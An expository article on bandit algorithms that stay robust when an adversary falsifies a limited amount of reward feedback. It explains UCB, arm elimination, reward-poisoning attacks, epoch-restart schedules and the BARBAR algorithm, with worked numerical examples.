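# Epoch restarts as a defence against adaptive adversaries with a finite corruption budget

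## Bandit learning under a limited amount of false feedback

An epoch restart is a defence for algorithms that learn by trial and error from feedback that somebody may be falsifying. The algorithm divides its running time into blocks called epochs. At the end of each epoch, it recomputes its estimates from a limited stretch of data, so that old false reports lose their influence. "Epoch restart" is not an established name, and the terms used in research papers are epoch-based, phased, batched or restarted algorithms. Much of the theory concerns a simple learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, and an attacker who can alter only a limited total amount of feedback.

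A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among K options, called arms, in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the original application as medical trials, where each patient gets one treatment and nobody learns how the same patient would have fared on another. Prominent modern uses include choosing which headline, advertisement or search result to show on a website.

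Suppose a website's owner has two ads and 10,000 visitors. Half of the visitors would click on ad A and 30% on ad B, but the owner doesn't know these rates. The owner can show each visitor only one ad and see whether they click on it. Showing each ad ten times doesn't reliably identify the better one, because about one time in four B will get at least as many clicks as A by luck. Sticking with the apparent winner after that risks showing the worse ad to every later visitor, while continuing to test both ads equally means showing the worse one to half of all visitors.

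An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Regret is the expected reward lost over T rounds by not always playing the best arm. Each time the site shows B, its regret grows by Δ, so showing B to all 10,000 visitors gives a regret of 2,000 clicks, and alternating between the two arms gives 1,000. With more than two arms, regret is the number of plays of each inferior arm times its gap, summed over those arms.

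A good learner does much better than alternating. After n plays of an arm, its average reward is, with high probability, within about √(log T / n) of the true mean. To separate two arms, the learner needs an error smaller than Δ, which takes on the order of log T / Δ² plays. Each play of an inferior arm loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss is about log T / Δ per inferior arm. The logarithm appears because misjudging which arm is better could spoil all the remaining rounds, so the learner has to keep the probability of a misjudgement at or below 1/T. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. A good learner therefore explores less over time, because once it has tried an inferior arm enough times, each further play loses Δ and adds little information.

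### Upper confidence bounds and elimination

Upper-confidence-bound learning, or UCB, scores each arm by the highest mean that is plausible given the data, and plays the arm with the highest score in each round. The score is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been played. An arm can score high because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been played, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to play it. Each play narrows the arm's margin, so an overrated arm's score falls as it is played. As long as all averages stay within their margins of the true means, the best arm's score is never below its true mean. An inferior arm can beat that score only while twice its own margin is at least as large as its gap Δ, and solving for n gives at most 8 log T / Δ² plays. For the two ads (with natural logarithms),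 this means at most about 1,840 showings of B among 10,000 visitors, or 370 lost clicks. With a million visitors, the limit rises only to about 2,760 showings.

Arm elimination, also known as successive elimination or active arm elimination, uses the same margins in another way. The learner plays all surviving arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its highest plausible mean falls below the lowest plausible mean of another. Eventually a single arm remains, or a few that are too close to separate. An arm with gap Δ survives for on the order of log T / Δ² plays, so the regret has the same form as for UCB. But if elimination drops the best arm by mistake, it never plays that arm again. UCB keeps every arm available, and in its original version, which uses log t in the margin instead of log T, where t is the current round, the margin of a neglected arm slowly widens until the learner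 tries it again. This difference hardly matters when the feedback is true, because the chance that any average ever leaves its margin is at most 2/T². But both guarantees assume that the rewards the learner sees come from the arms.

### An attacker with a budget

Click fraud breaks that assumption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the model and motivates it with the example of a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain ad but never clicks on it. This makes the ad's click rate look very low, which benefits its competitor. Fake reviews similarly make a restaurant look worse on a recommendation platform. The cause can also be innocent, such as building work next door that makes the restaurant less pleasant for a few months.

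In all these cases most of the feedback is genuine, a situation the older theory handled badly. Algorithms such as UCB assume that every reward is genuine, while algorithms such as Exp3 allow for an adversary choosing every reward to mislead them. Algorithms of the second kind are hard to mislead, but they guarantee regret no better than about √(KT), and they cannot take advantage of nearly all the input being ordinary random noise. The corruption model covers the cases between these two extremes, where only a limited amount of the feedback is false.

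Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, set out each round as follows:

1. Every arm produces a random true reward between 0 and 1 from its own fixed distribution.
2. The attacker sees all K true rewards and replaces them with altered ones, which must also lie between 0 and 1.
3. The learner picks an arm, possibly at random, and sees the altered reward of that arm and nothing else.

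The corruption in a round is the largest change that the attacker made to any arm, and C adds this up over all rounds:

C = Σₜ maxᵢ |altered reward of arm i in round t − true reward of arm i in round t|

Suppose that in one round the attacker lowers arm A's reward from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises arm B's from 0.3 to 0.7. The round uses 0.7 of the attacker's budget, the larger of the two changes, so the change to B adds nothing. The attacker uses the 0.7 even if the learner picks a third arm and sees no false reward. No round can use more than 1. An attacker with a budget of 50 can therefore falsify 50 rounds completely, or change rewards by up to 0.1 in each of 500 rounds.

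Lykouris and colleagues treat C as an upper bound on the attacker's total corruption in every run. Gupta and colleagues use the actual total, which is random because the attacker reacts to random rewards and to the learner's random choices. A regret bound that grows with the actual total also holds when the upper bound replaces it, so C can be read as a budget in both papers. In the main setting of both, the learner does not know C.

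The attacker is adaptive, so it may base each round's corruption on the learner's earlier picks, all earlier rewards, and the current round's true rewards. It can wait until the learner is easy to mislead, and it can save its budget in rounds where bad luck already makes the best arm look poor. In the version of Lykouris and colleagues, it also sees the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose among the arms.

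The attacker does not see which arm the learner picks before altering the reward, but this only helps a learner that randomises. UCB and elimination follow fixed rules, so an attacker who knows the rule and the history can compute the next pick. An attacker who always sees the pick first is a stronger opponent, and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this case as a separate model. According to *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), this model amounts to counting only changes to the arm the learner plays towards the attacker's budget.

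### The damage no learner can avoid

An attacker with budget C can make any learner lose reward on the order of C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. Without interference, playing each arm once reveals which is better. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. Each swap changes both rewards by 1 and uses 1 unit of the budget, so the attacker uses C units in expectation.

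During those rounds the learner sees a 1 half of the time and a 0 half of the time, whichever arm it plays and whichever arm is good, so its data carry no information about which arm to choose. Suppose a fair coin toss before the first round decides which arm is good. Any rule then picks the wrong arm in half of the 2C rounds on average, and each wrong pick loses 1, so the expected regret is C. The expected regret must therefore be at least C for at least one of the two arrangements. The argument works for every C up to T/2.

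Knowing the corruption budget C does not let a learner avoid regret of order C. The learner can work out that the first 2C rounds are worthless as evidence, ignore them, and start afresh in round 2C + 1, but it still has to play some arm in each of those rounds. For the same reason, restarts cannot push the regret below order C. Acting on false data long after the attacker has stopped corrupting the feedback can cause losses far greater than C, and a restart might prevent this.

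The swaps keep to the budget only on average, so an unlucky attacker could exceed it. Lykouris and colleagues give a variant that avoids this. The attacker makes the two arms look identical in the first C rounds, which uses at most 1 unit of the budget per round. The learner can do no better than guess, so its expected regret is C/2.

### Which rewards count

The lower bound measures regret on the true rewards, using the true mean of each arm the learner played, regardless of the rewards it observed. This is the natural choice for click fraud and fake reviews, because the platform wants to do well with its real customers and gains nothing from a bot's responses. In their main results, Lykouris and colleagues instead use the falsified rewards, comparing the altered rewards the learner collected with those the best single arm would have brought. That suits cases in which the disturbance really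 affects people, as with the restaurant next to the building site, where the diners do have a worse evening.

The choice between true and falsified rewards matters a good deal in the swapping example. Measured on the falsified rewards, playing the bad arm loses 1 in a round without a swap and gains 1 in a round with one. These cancel, so apart from chance fluctuations the learner's regret over the first 2C rounds is zero, although it has given up C in true reward. This is how Exp3 can guarantee regret of order √T on the falsified rewards at any level of corruption, even though no algorithm can guarantee that on the true rewards once C is much larger than √T.

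Lykouris and colleagues show that an order-C loss can remain even when regret is computed from the falsified rewards. For some levels of corruption, an algorithm with the usual regret of about log T / Δ on honest data must suffer falsified-reward regret of order C with constant probability. The proof relies on the fact that such an algorithm explores less and less often, which leaves long stretches in which it hardly tries the apparently worse arm. An attacker who corrupts all the feedback before such a stretch can keep the algorithm away from the best arm until the stretch ends.

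Gupta and colleagues consider a third count, which includes only the rounds that the attacker left alone, and find that the order-C lower bound also holds for it. In the swapping example, the attacker leaves about C rounds alone, and the learner picks the wrong arm in half of them. The true and falsified counts differ by at most order C, so a guarantee for one that already includes a term of that size carries over to the other.

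## When discarding old data wastes the attacker's budget

An attacker with budget C can make standard algorithms lose far more than the order-C loss that no learner can avoid. Suppose elimination chooses between the two ads for 10,000 visitors. Average click rates lie between 0 and 1, so elimination cannot drop either ad until both margins are below one half, which takes 74 showings of each. An attacker who controls those 148 recorded responses can use at most 148 units of the budget to make elimination drop ad A, the better one. Elimination never shows A again, so the site loses nearly 2,000 clicks. With a million visitors, the attacker needs at most 222 units and the site loses nearly 200,000 clicks.

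The damage grows in proportion to T, while the corruption needed grows only with log T. Lykouris and colleagues state this as a general weakness of elimination, because false data in the first O(log T) rounds can remove the best arm.

UCB never drops an arm for good, but an attacker can still mislead it with a small budget. With the fixed log T margin and a million visitors, A's score falls below 0.3, the true click rate of B, after about 310 showings of A without a recorded click. B's score almost certainly stays above 0.3, so the learner does not return to A. Half of those 310 visitors would not have clicked anyway, so the false reports use only about 155 units.

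### What it costs to steer a standard algorithm

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) calculated how much an attacker must alter rewards to make the learner play one particular inferior arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker does not know the arms' mean rewards, but sees the learner's pick and its true reward before altering the reward. Total changes of order log T are enough against both UCB and ε-greedy, which plays the arm with the best average so far except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it picks at random.

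The simulations used two arms. In 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.1, ε-greedy played the inferior arm 6 times without an attack and 9,994 times with one. In 10 million rounds, UCB played the inferior arm 156 times without an attack and in all but 2 rounds with one. The attacker made large changes near the start of the UCB runs, and its total corruption rose slowly after that.

The attacker needs so little corruption because a good learner soon stops trying arms that look inferior. Once false feedback has made the best arm look bad, the learner avoids it, and the attacker has to act only on the rare occasions when the learner tries it again. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that this holds generally. An attacker who sees each pick can use corruption of order log T to steer any algorithm whose regret on honest data is of order log T, without knowing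 which algorithm it is. Steering an algorithm that explores more takes more corruption, but *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that the total is still a vanishing fraction of T for every algorithm, including Exp3, whose average regret per round tends to zero.

Attacking UCB takes even less corruption. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the amount needed to about √log T per arm and proved that no attack can do much better. As T grows from 10,000 rounds to a million, √log T rises by 22%, while the possible damage rises a hundredfold. Zuo also proved that steering ε-greedy takes corruption of at least order Δ log T, and suggests that UCB, perhaps the most popular bandit algorithm, may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms.

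Both Jun et al. and Zuo let the attacker change a single reward by any amount, whereas the corruption model keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Such a limit need not change how the attacker's required budget grows with T. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) considers an attacker who can only add fake data within fixed bounds, and this attacker still needs a budget of order log T per arm.

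Attackers who must finish before the learner starts are an exception. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) finds that misleading UCB for all T rounds can then take on the order of T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3) fake samples, which is about 30,000 for two arms and a million rounds, up to a constant factor. This rate applies in what the paper calls the near-boundary regime, and is expected when the promoted arm's true reward is close to the lowest possible. The attacker cannot make the other arms look much worse than that, so it must also make the promoted arm look better, and honest rewards gradually dilute the fake ones. A short early attack can therefore require many fake samples, although it needed few for the two ads, where B earned a click from 30% of its visitors.

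Collecting data in blocks does not solve the problem by itself. Liu and Shroff also tested learners that update only after a batch of 1,000 rounds, with an attacker who can alter the batch before the update. The attacker promoted the worst of five arms, and every attack in 1,000 trials succeeded. The changes, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, were less than 10% of the rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB and less than 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and plays the arm with the highest draw.

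### The price of misleading one epoch

A restart limits how long a poisoning attack can do harm. After a full restart, nothing learned earlier affects the learner, so an attacker who wants to keep it on the wrong arm has to mislead it again. Misleading the learner for one epoch takes an amount of corruption p. Without restarts, the attacker uses p once and the learner may lose ΔT, the gap times all T rounds. With a restart every W rounds, the same amount of corruption causes a loss of at most ΔW.

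A simple model shows what the learner gains and what it pays. The model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It has one inferior arm with gap Δ, and the learner restarts fully every W rounds. Relearning which arm is better costs J in regret per epoch. By spending p at the start of an epoch, the attacker can make the learner play the inferior arm until the next restart. There are T/W epochs, and a budget of C is enough to poison C/p of them, so the total loss is about

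TJ/W + (C/p)ΔW

The loss in an epoch is at most ΔW, the loss from playing the inferior arm throughout, so the formula overstates the loss when either term approaches ΔW in every epoch.

Longer epochs reduce the first term, because the learner has to relearn less often, but they increase the second, because each poisoned epoch does more damage. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to W is zero:

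−TJ/W² + CΔ/p = 0, which gives W = √(TJp/(CΔ))

At this length the two terms are equal and sum to 2√(TJCΔ/p). Epochs can be longer when poisoning takes more corruption, but should be shorter when the attacker's budget or the gap is larger. A similar balance sets the restart interval when the environment itself drifts.

### A worked example

Let T = 1,000,000, Δ = 0.1, J = 100, p = 50 and C = 500. The loss from relearning is close to log T / Δ, which is 138 here, and the attacker's budget is enough to poison ten epochs. The formula gives a best epoch length of W = 10,000, which makes 100 epochs. Relearning loses 100 in each epoch, or 10,000 overall, and the ten poisoned epochs lose 1,000 each, for a total of about 20,000. This is slightly too high because it adds relearning losses to poisoned epochs that already have the maximum loss. The table caps each epoch's loss at ΔW.

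| Epoch length W | Epochs | Epochs poisoned | Loss without an attack | Loss with C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 (no restarts) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |

The worst possible loss is 100,000, which comes from playing the inferior arm in every round. Epochs of 1,000 rounds produce this loss even without an attacker, because the learner uses each epoch to find out which arm is better and then discards the answer. With epochs of 100,000 rounds, the attacker can poison all ten and cause the same loss. A learner that never restarts loses just as much, but the attacker needs only 50 units of its budget, leaving 450 unused.

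Restarts help only if the epoch length lies between two limits. An epoch must be longer than J/Δ, here 1,000 rounds, or relearning takes up all of it. It must also be shorter than pT/C, here 100,000 rounds, or the attacker has enough budget to poison every epoch. The best length is the geometric mean of the two limits. The upper limit falls as the budget grows and meets the lower one at C = 50,000, beyond which no fixed epoch length helps.

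The best length also depends on C, which the learner usually does not know. Suppose it prepares for a budget of 500 by using 100 epochs of 10,000 rounds, but the attacker has 5,000. The attacker can then poison every epoch, and the loss is 100,000 again. Epochs of about 3,200 rounds would have reduced it to about 53,000. If there is no attacker, the learner with 10,000-round epochs still loses 10,000, a hundred times the 100 it would lose without restarts.

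Even with the best fixed epoch length, the learner loses about 20,000, while the unavoidable loss is on the order of C, which is 500. Exp3 has regret of about √(KT) on the falsified rewards, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, and converting this to true rewards adds at most 2C. The total here is a few thousand, provided the attacker cannot see the learner's pick before acting. Without an attack, Exp3 would also lose much more than 100, but less than the restarting learner does. Fixed-length restarts therefore make the attacker use more of its budget for the same damage, but they are not a good defence overall, at least while p does not depend on epoch length.

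### When only the opening rounds are corrupt

The learner can do much better if it knows that the corruption comes first. Suppose the attacker can falsify feedback only in the first C rounds, and the learner does not know C. For this case Gupta and colleagues propose running elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each epoch is twice as long as the last. They state that its regret is of order C plus the normal cost of learning, up to logarithmic factors. They give no proof, but the reasoning is short:

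1. The epoch that contains round C starts no later than round C. It ends before round 2C, because each epoch runs until the round number has doubled.
2. The learner can therefore act on false data in fewer than 2C rounds. It loses at most 1 in each, so the loss is at most 2C.
3. Every later epoch starts with no old data and sees only true rewards, so it has the normal regret of about log T / Δ per inferior arm.
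4. There are at most about log₂ T epochs, which multiplies the normal regret by a logarithmic factor.

The doubling schedule needs no estimate of C. If the corruption lasts longer, the learner takes longer to recover, but it never acts on false data for more than about twice as long as the attack. It also restarts rarely, with 20 epochs in a million rounds compared with 100 under the best fixed schedule.

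With Δ = 0.1 and J = 100, the first ten epochs together contain 1,023 rounds and can lose at most about 100. The other ten lose about 100 each through relearning, for a total of about 1,100. If the attacker corrupts only the first 500 rounds, this limit does not change, because the affected epochs are too short for the learner to learn much. If the attacker corrupts the first 50,000 rounds, the learner would be misled until round 65,535 at the latest. The learner would lose at most about 6,600 by then and about 400 in the four remaining epochs. Elimination without restarts could lose 100,000 in either case, because it might permanently eliminate the best arm during the attack.

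### When the attacker waits

The doubling schedule is safe only if the attacker has to stop early. An adaptive attacker can wait for later epochs, which are more attractive targets because they are longer. The last epoch in the example starts at round 524,288 and covers the remaining 475,713 rounds. If the attacker saves its budget and spends 50 units at the start of that epoch, the learner picks the wrong arm. No restart follows to correct the mistake, so the learner keeps that arm to the end and loses about 47,600.

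The attacker can use all 500 units to poison each of the last ten epochs, which together contain all but 1,023 of the million rounds. The loss is then almost 100,000, about as much as without any restarts. When the attacker had to use the same budget in the opening rounds, it added nothing to the limit on the loss. Misleading an epoch still takes 50 units, however long the epoch is, because elimination decides after a short period of exploration, but the damage grows with the epoch's length.

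The fixed schedule gives the attacker no such reason to wait, because the learner can lose the same amount in every epoch. But the learner has to relearn much more often, so its regret grows with √T.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a related danger in linear bandits, where each arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features. Its algorithm eliminates arms in epochs. Because it is not given the attacker's budget C, it allows for a certain amount of corruption in each epoch, and from some epoch onwards this allowance halves each time. If C is below a stated limit, the attacker cannot overcome the allowance in the early epochs. Once the allowance has fallen below C, however, the attacker can use its budget in later epochs to force the algorithm to eliminate good arms. The paper's analysis therefore has to include the extra regret from losing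 the best arm.

### Making longer epochs more expensive to poison

Both schedules have the same weakness. The amount of corruption needed to poison a decision depends on how much evidence supports it, and the damage depends on how long the learner acts on it. Elimination decides early and relies on that decision for the rest of the epoch, so the same amount of corruption does more damage in a longer epoch.

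A learner that knows C can protect the best arm from elimination without restarting. Lykouris and colleagues widen an arm's margin after n plays by C/n, the most that corruption of size C can shift the average of n rewards. With high probability, the learner then never eliminates the best arm, whatever an attacker with budget C does. The wider margins also keep inferior arms in play for longer, and regret becomes about (log T + C)/Δ per inferior arm. In the worked example this is on the order of 5,000, and the learner incurs it even if nobody attacks.

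The learner can instead spread its evidence over the whole epoch, so that the corruption needed to mislead it grows with the epoch's length. Suppose the learner picks arms at random, with fixed probabilities, throughout an epoch of W rounds. The attacker must choose each round's corruption before it sees the pick, so it cannot target the rounds in which the learner samples a particular arm. Gupta and colleagues show that corruption totalling Cₘ within the epoch then shifts an arm's average by at most about 2Cₘ/W, apart from ordinary random error. This bound holds even for an arm that the learner rarely plays, because most of the corruption aimed at that arm falls in rounds when the learner plays a different one.

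To make the inferior arm look as good as the best one, the attacker has to close a gap of Δ. It can lower one average and raise the other, so the shifts add up to at most 4Cₘ/W. If random error is small, the poisoning price is therefore at least ΔW/4. Putting this into the attack term gives

(C/p)ΔW = (4C/(ΔW)) × ΔW = 4C

W has cancelled out, as it does whenever p is proportional to W. If p = aW for some constant a, the attack term is CΔ/a for every epoch length. Doubling the epoch length doubles the damage from a successful attack but halves the number of epochs the attacker can poison within the budget. The relearning term TJ/W still falls as epochs get longer, so the learner no longer has a reason to keep them short.

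In the worked example, poisoning an epoch of 10,000 rounds would now take at least 250 units instead of 50, so a budget of 500 would cover at most two such epochs. Poisoning an epoch of 100,000 rounds would take at least 2,500 units, more than the attacker's whole budget.

BARBAR, an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, chooses its arms in each epoch using evidence from the epoch before, since a learner cannot have a whole epoch's evidence at the start of that epoch. False data in one epoch then do harm in the next, so the attack term becomes 4C times the ratio of the next epoch's length to the current one's. Under the doubling schedule, misleading the learner for the last epoch would mean corrupting the 262,144 rounds before it, which would take at least about 6,600 units of the attacker's budget, where 50 used to be enough. Epochs can therefore grow very long without becoming easy targets,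 as long as none is many times longer than the one before.

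## The BARBAR algorithm: growing epochs that use only recent data

BARBAR improved on Lykouris and colleagues' earlier defence, which never discards data. That defence runs several copies of arm elimination side by side and limits how much false feedback reaches each copy.

### Slower layers that see less corruption

The simplest version assumes C is known and runs two copies of an arm-elimination algorithm, each with its own averages. In each round, a random draw selects the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The attacker must fix the corruption before the draw, so on average only one unit of a budget of C reaches the slow copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units. Slightly wider margins are enough to absorb this corruption, so the slow copy almost never drops the best arm. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast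 copy must drop it too. If nobody attacks, the fast copy finds the best arm quickly, and regret stays at the usual level of about log T / Δ per inferior arm.

When the learner does not know C, Lykouris and colleagues use about log₂ T copies, which they call layers. Layer ℓ acts with probability 2^(−ℓ), and layer 1 also takes the small probability left over. If C is 500, layer 9 acts in about one round in 512, so it receives about one unit of corruption, and slower layers receive less. The learner need not know which layers are safe, because when a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. Lykouris and colleagues describe this as a race in which the fast layers choose an arm early and the slow ones later confirm or overrule the choice.

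This protection takes a long time to work. Layer 9 must play an inferior arm on the order of log T / Δ² times before dropping it, and until then the misled faster layers may play that arm in nearly every round. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 plays. Layer 9 plays about one round in 512, so it needs more than 700,000 rounds, in which the learner can lose 70,000 of a possible 100,000. The loss is the normal loss without corruption multiplied by C. With more arms, each layer also has to divide its plays among them, which adds a factor of K. Up to logarithms, the guarantee is KC × Σ 1/Δᵢ.

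A learner that knows C and widens its margins by C/n does better than this. Lykouris and colleagues point out that its attack term can be C instead of C/Δ. The extra margin becomes small compared with Δ after about C/Δ plays, and each of those plays loses Δ. The layered scheme cannot improve in the same way, because C enters its guarantee as a waiting time, not as an error in an average.

### One epoch of BARBAR

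BARBAR's regret bound adds a term for the corruption to the usual regret, whereas the layered scheme's bound multiplies the two. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", because the algorithm always gives an arm with poor results another trial.

The learner needs to know T and a permitted failure probability δ, but not C. It sets λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T). Write gᵢ(m) for its estimate of arm i's gap at the end of epoch m. All estimates start at 1. In epoch m, the learner does the following:

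1. It plans nᵢ = λ / gᵢ(m−1)² plays of each arm i.
2. It makes the epoch Nₘ = Σ nᵢ rounds long.
3. In every round of the epoch it picks arm i with probability nᵢ/Nₘ.
4. At the end it computes rᵢ = Sᵢ/nᵢ, where Sᵢ is the total reward it saw from arm i in this epoch alone.
5. It sets a reference value for the best arm, r* = maxᵢ (rᵢ − gᵢ(m−1)/16).
6. It sets the new estimates, gᵢ(m) = max(2⁻ᵐ, r* − rᵢ).

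The planned number of plays is the usual 1/Δ² count, with the estimated gap in place of the true one. Arms that look bad get few plays, so their averages are noisy. Without the subtraction in step 5, a lucky average from one of these arms could set the reference too high.

The floor of 2⁻ᵐ in step 6 limits an arm to λ4ᵐ plays in the next epoch. Without it, an arm that looked as good as the best would have an estimated gap of zero and an infinite number of planned plays. The arm that sets the reference always has an estimated gap equal to the floor, since its average is at least r*. Epoch m therefore lasts at least λ4ᵐ⁻¹ rounds and at most K times that, so epochs grow roughly fourfold from one to the next.

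If ads A and B have click rates of 50% and 30% and there is no noise, A's estimated gap at the start of epoch 4 is at the floor of 0.125 and B's is about 0.18. The learner plans 64λ plays of A and about 29λ of B, so B gets 31% of the epoch. In epoch 5, A gets 256λ plays and B gets about 27λ, or 10%. B's share falls to about 2.5% in epoch 6, because A's planned plays quadruple each epoch while B's hardly change.

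Step 4 has a small flaw. The learner divides by the planned number of plays, so an arm played more often than planned can have an average above 1. An estimated gap could then exceed 1, and the planned number of plays could fall below λ, which the proof assumes is the minimum. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) caps the averages at 1 in its revised version of the algorithm.

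### What the learner discards and what it keeps

At the end of an epoch, BARBAR discards all reward totals and averages. It keeps only the estimated gap for each arm and the epoch count that sets the floor. This is a partial restart, because a full restart would also reset every estimated gap to 1.

The old gap estimates determine how often the learner plays each arm in the next epoch, how long that epoch lasts and how much noise step 5 allows for. If an attack distorts an estimate, the learner may play the wrong arm for one epoch and may measure some arms less precisely than it should. But the old false data cannot bias the new averages, which use only rewards from the new epoch.

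### How random picks dilute corruption

Suppose epoch m has 10,000 rounds and the learner plans to play some arm 100 times, so it picks that arm with probability 1% in each round. The attacker lowers the arm's reward from 1 to 0 in 200 rounds, so the corruption in the epoch is Cₘ = 200. The learner plays the arm in about two of those rounds, which lowers the arm's average observed reward by about 2/100 = 0.02.

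In general, the corruption that reaches arm i is on average at most (nᵢ/Nₘ) × Cₘ. Dividing by nᵢ shows that the arm's average reward shifts by at most Cₘ/Nₘ on average, however often the arm is played. If the attacker knew in advance which rounds the arm would get, 2 units of corruption would be enough to produce the same shift of 0.02. An attacker who sees each pick before altering the reward can target the arm in the same way, so this argument does not apply to that case.

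Luck may still favour the attacker, who can also adapt to the luck so far. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by looking at the difference, in each round, between the corruption that reaches the arm and its expected value. Whatever happened earlier, this difference is zero on average, because the pick is independent of the corruption in that round. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and standard inequalities keep its sum small. The result is

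|rᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ 2Cₘ/Nₘ + gᵢ(m−1)/16

where μᵢ is the arm's true mean. The second term covers ordinary noise. An average over λ/g² plays has an error proportional to g, and the factor of 1024 in λ brings it down to a sixteenth of g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every arm in every epoch, and the learner never plays an arm more than twice as often as planned. The rest of the proof assumes that both are true.

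### How old corruption fades

False data from an earlier epoch can affect a new estimate in only one way. They distort the old gap estimates, which determine the size of the noise term. Regret depends on how often the learner plays inferior arms, so the dangerous error is an estimate that is too small. When the learner subtracts rᵢ from r*, the result can fall short of the true gap by at most

4Cₘ/Nₘ + g*(m−1)/8 + gᵢ(m−1)/16

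where g* is the estimated gap of the best arm. Suppose earlier corruption inflated both old estimates by as much as 2ρ. The new estimate inherits an error of at most (1/8 + 1/16) × 2ρ, which is 3ρ/8. Gupta and colleagues track the accumulated effect with a quantity they call the discounted corruption rate:

ρₘ = 2Cₘ/Nₘ + ρₘ₋₁/8

Written out over all epochs up to m, this is

ρₘ = Σₛ 2Cₛ / (8ᵐ⁻ˢ Nₛ)

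Corruption counts in full in the epoch where it happens and loses seven eighths of its weight with each later epoch. The estimated gap then stays within two limits:

Δᵢ/2 − 3ρₘ − ¾ × 2⁻ᵐ ≤ gᵢ(m) ≤ 2(Δᵢ + 2⁻ᵐ + ρₘ)

The proof uses the upper limit mainly to control the noise term in the next epoch. The lower limit bounds regret. If corruption is small and the epoch is late enough, an inferior arm's estimated gap cannot fall far below its true gap, so the learner plays that arm only about as often as it would with uncorrupted data.

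The rate of one eighth comes from setting the noise term to one sixteenth. A smaller noise term would make old corruption fade faster, but halving it would require λ to be four times as large, and the learner would have to take the extra samples in every epoch, even without an attack.

### One burst followed through four epochs

Assume for simplicity that each epoch is four times as long as the one before. Suppose the attacker uses 500 units of corruption in an epoch of 10,000 rounds and none after that. The corruption does no harm in that epoch, because the learner fixed its sampling probabilities before the epoch began. At its end, the discounted corruption rate is 2 × 500/10,000 = 0.1.

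| Epoch after the burst | Rounds | Rate ρ at its start | ρ × rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| Second | 160,000 | 0.0125 | 2,000 |
| Third | 640,000 | 0.0016 | 1,000 |
| Fourth | 2,560,000 | 0.0002 | 500 |

The last column gives an upper limit, up to a constant factor, on the loss that corruption can cause through each arm in an epoch. Corruption can hide an arm's gap only if the gap is at most a fixed multiple of ρ, so each wrong pick it causes loses at most that multiple. From one epoch to the next, the length grows fourfold and ρ shrinks eightfold, so the limit halves. The last column sums to less than 8,000, or 16 times the corruption, however many epochs follow.

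The actual loss can be much smaller. If two ads have a gap of 0.1, the burst can make them look equal by lowering the better ad's average by about 0.05 and raising the other's by the same amount. In the next epoch, the learner shows each ad about 20,000 times and loses 2,000 clicks. But that epoch also produces 40,000 uncorrupted responses, which show the gap again. By the second epoch after the burst, its remaining effect can hide only much smaller gaps, and overlooking those loses fewer clicks.

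If each epoch were eight times as long as the one before, the last column would stay at 8,000 for every later epoch, and the total would grow with the number of epochs. If epochs grew even faster, one early burst would do more harm the longer the learner ran.

### Adding up the regret

The learner loses Δᵢ on each play of arm i and plays it at most 2nᵢ times in an epoch. To limit the total, Gupta and colleagues distinguish three situations for each arm and epoch:

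- The epoch is too early for the arm's gap to show, because Δᵢ is at most 4/2ᵐ. The floor on the estimates keeps the planned plays at or below λ4ᵐ⁻¹, so the planned loss Δᵢnᵢ is at most 4λ/Δᵢ.
- The gap is large enough to show and ρₘ₋₁ is less than Δᵢ/32. The estimated gap is then at least Δᵢ/32, and the planned loss is at most 1024λ/Δᵢ. This is still the normal cost of learning, apart from the constant.
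- The gap is large enough to show, but ρₘ₋₁ is at least Δᵢ/32. Corruption may have hidden the gap completely, so the arm may get the full λ4ᵐ⁻¹ plays. Each of them loses at most 32ρₘ₋₁, and the planned loss is at most 8λρₘ₋₁4ᵐ.

The first two situations add the usual regret once per epoch, and there are at most log₂ T epochs. Only the third involves the attacker. Epoch s has at least λ4ˢ⁻¹ rounds, so the λ in the corrupted epoch's length cancels the λ in the limit for the third situation. This leaves a multiple of Cₛ that halves with every later epoch, as in the table. Summing over epochs gives order C for each inferior arm, and summing over arms gives order KC.

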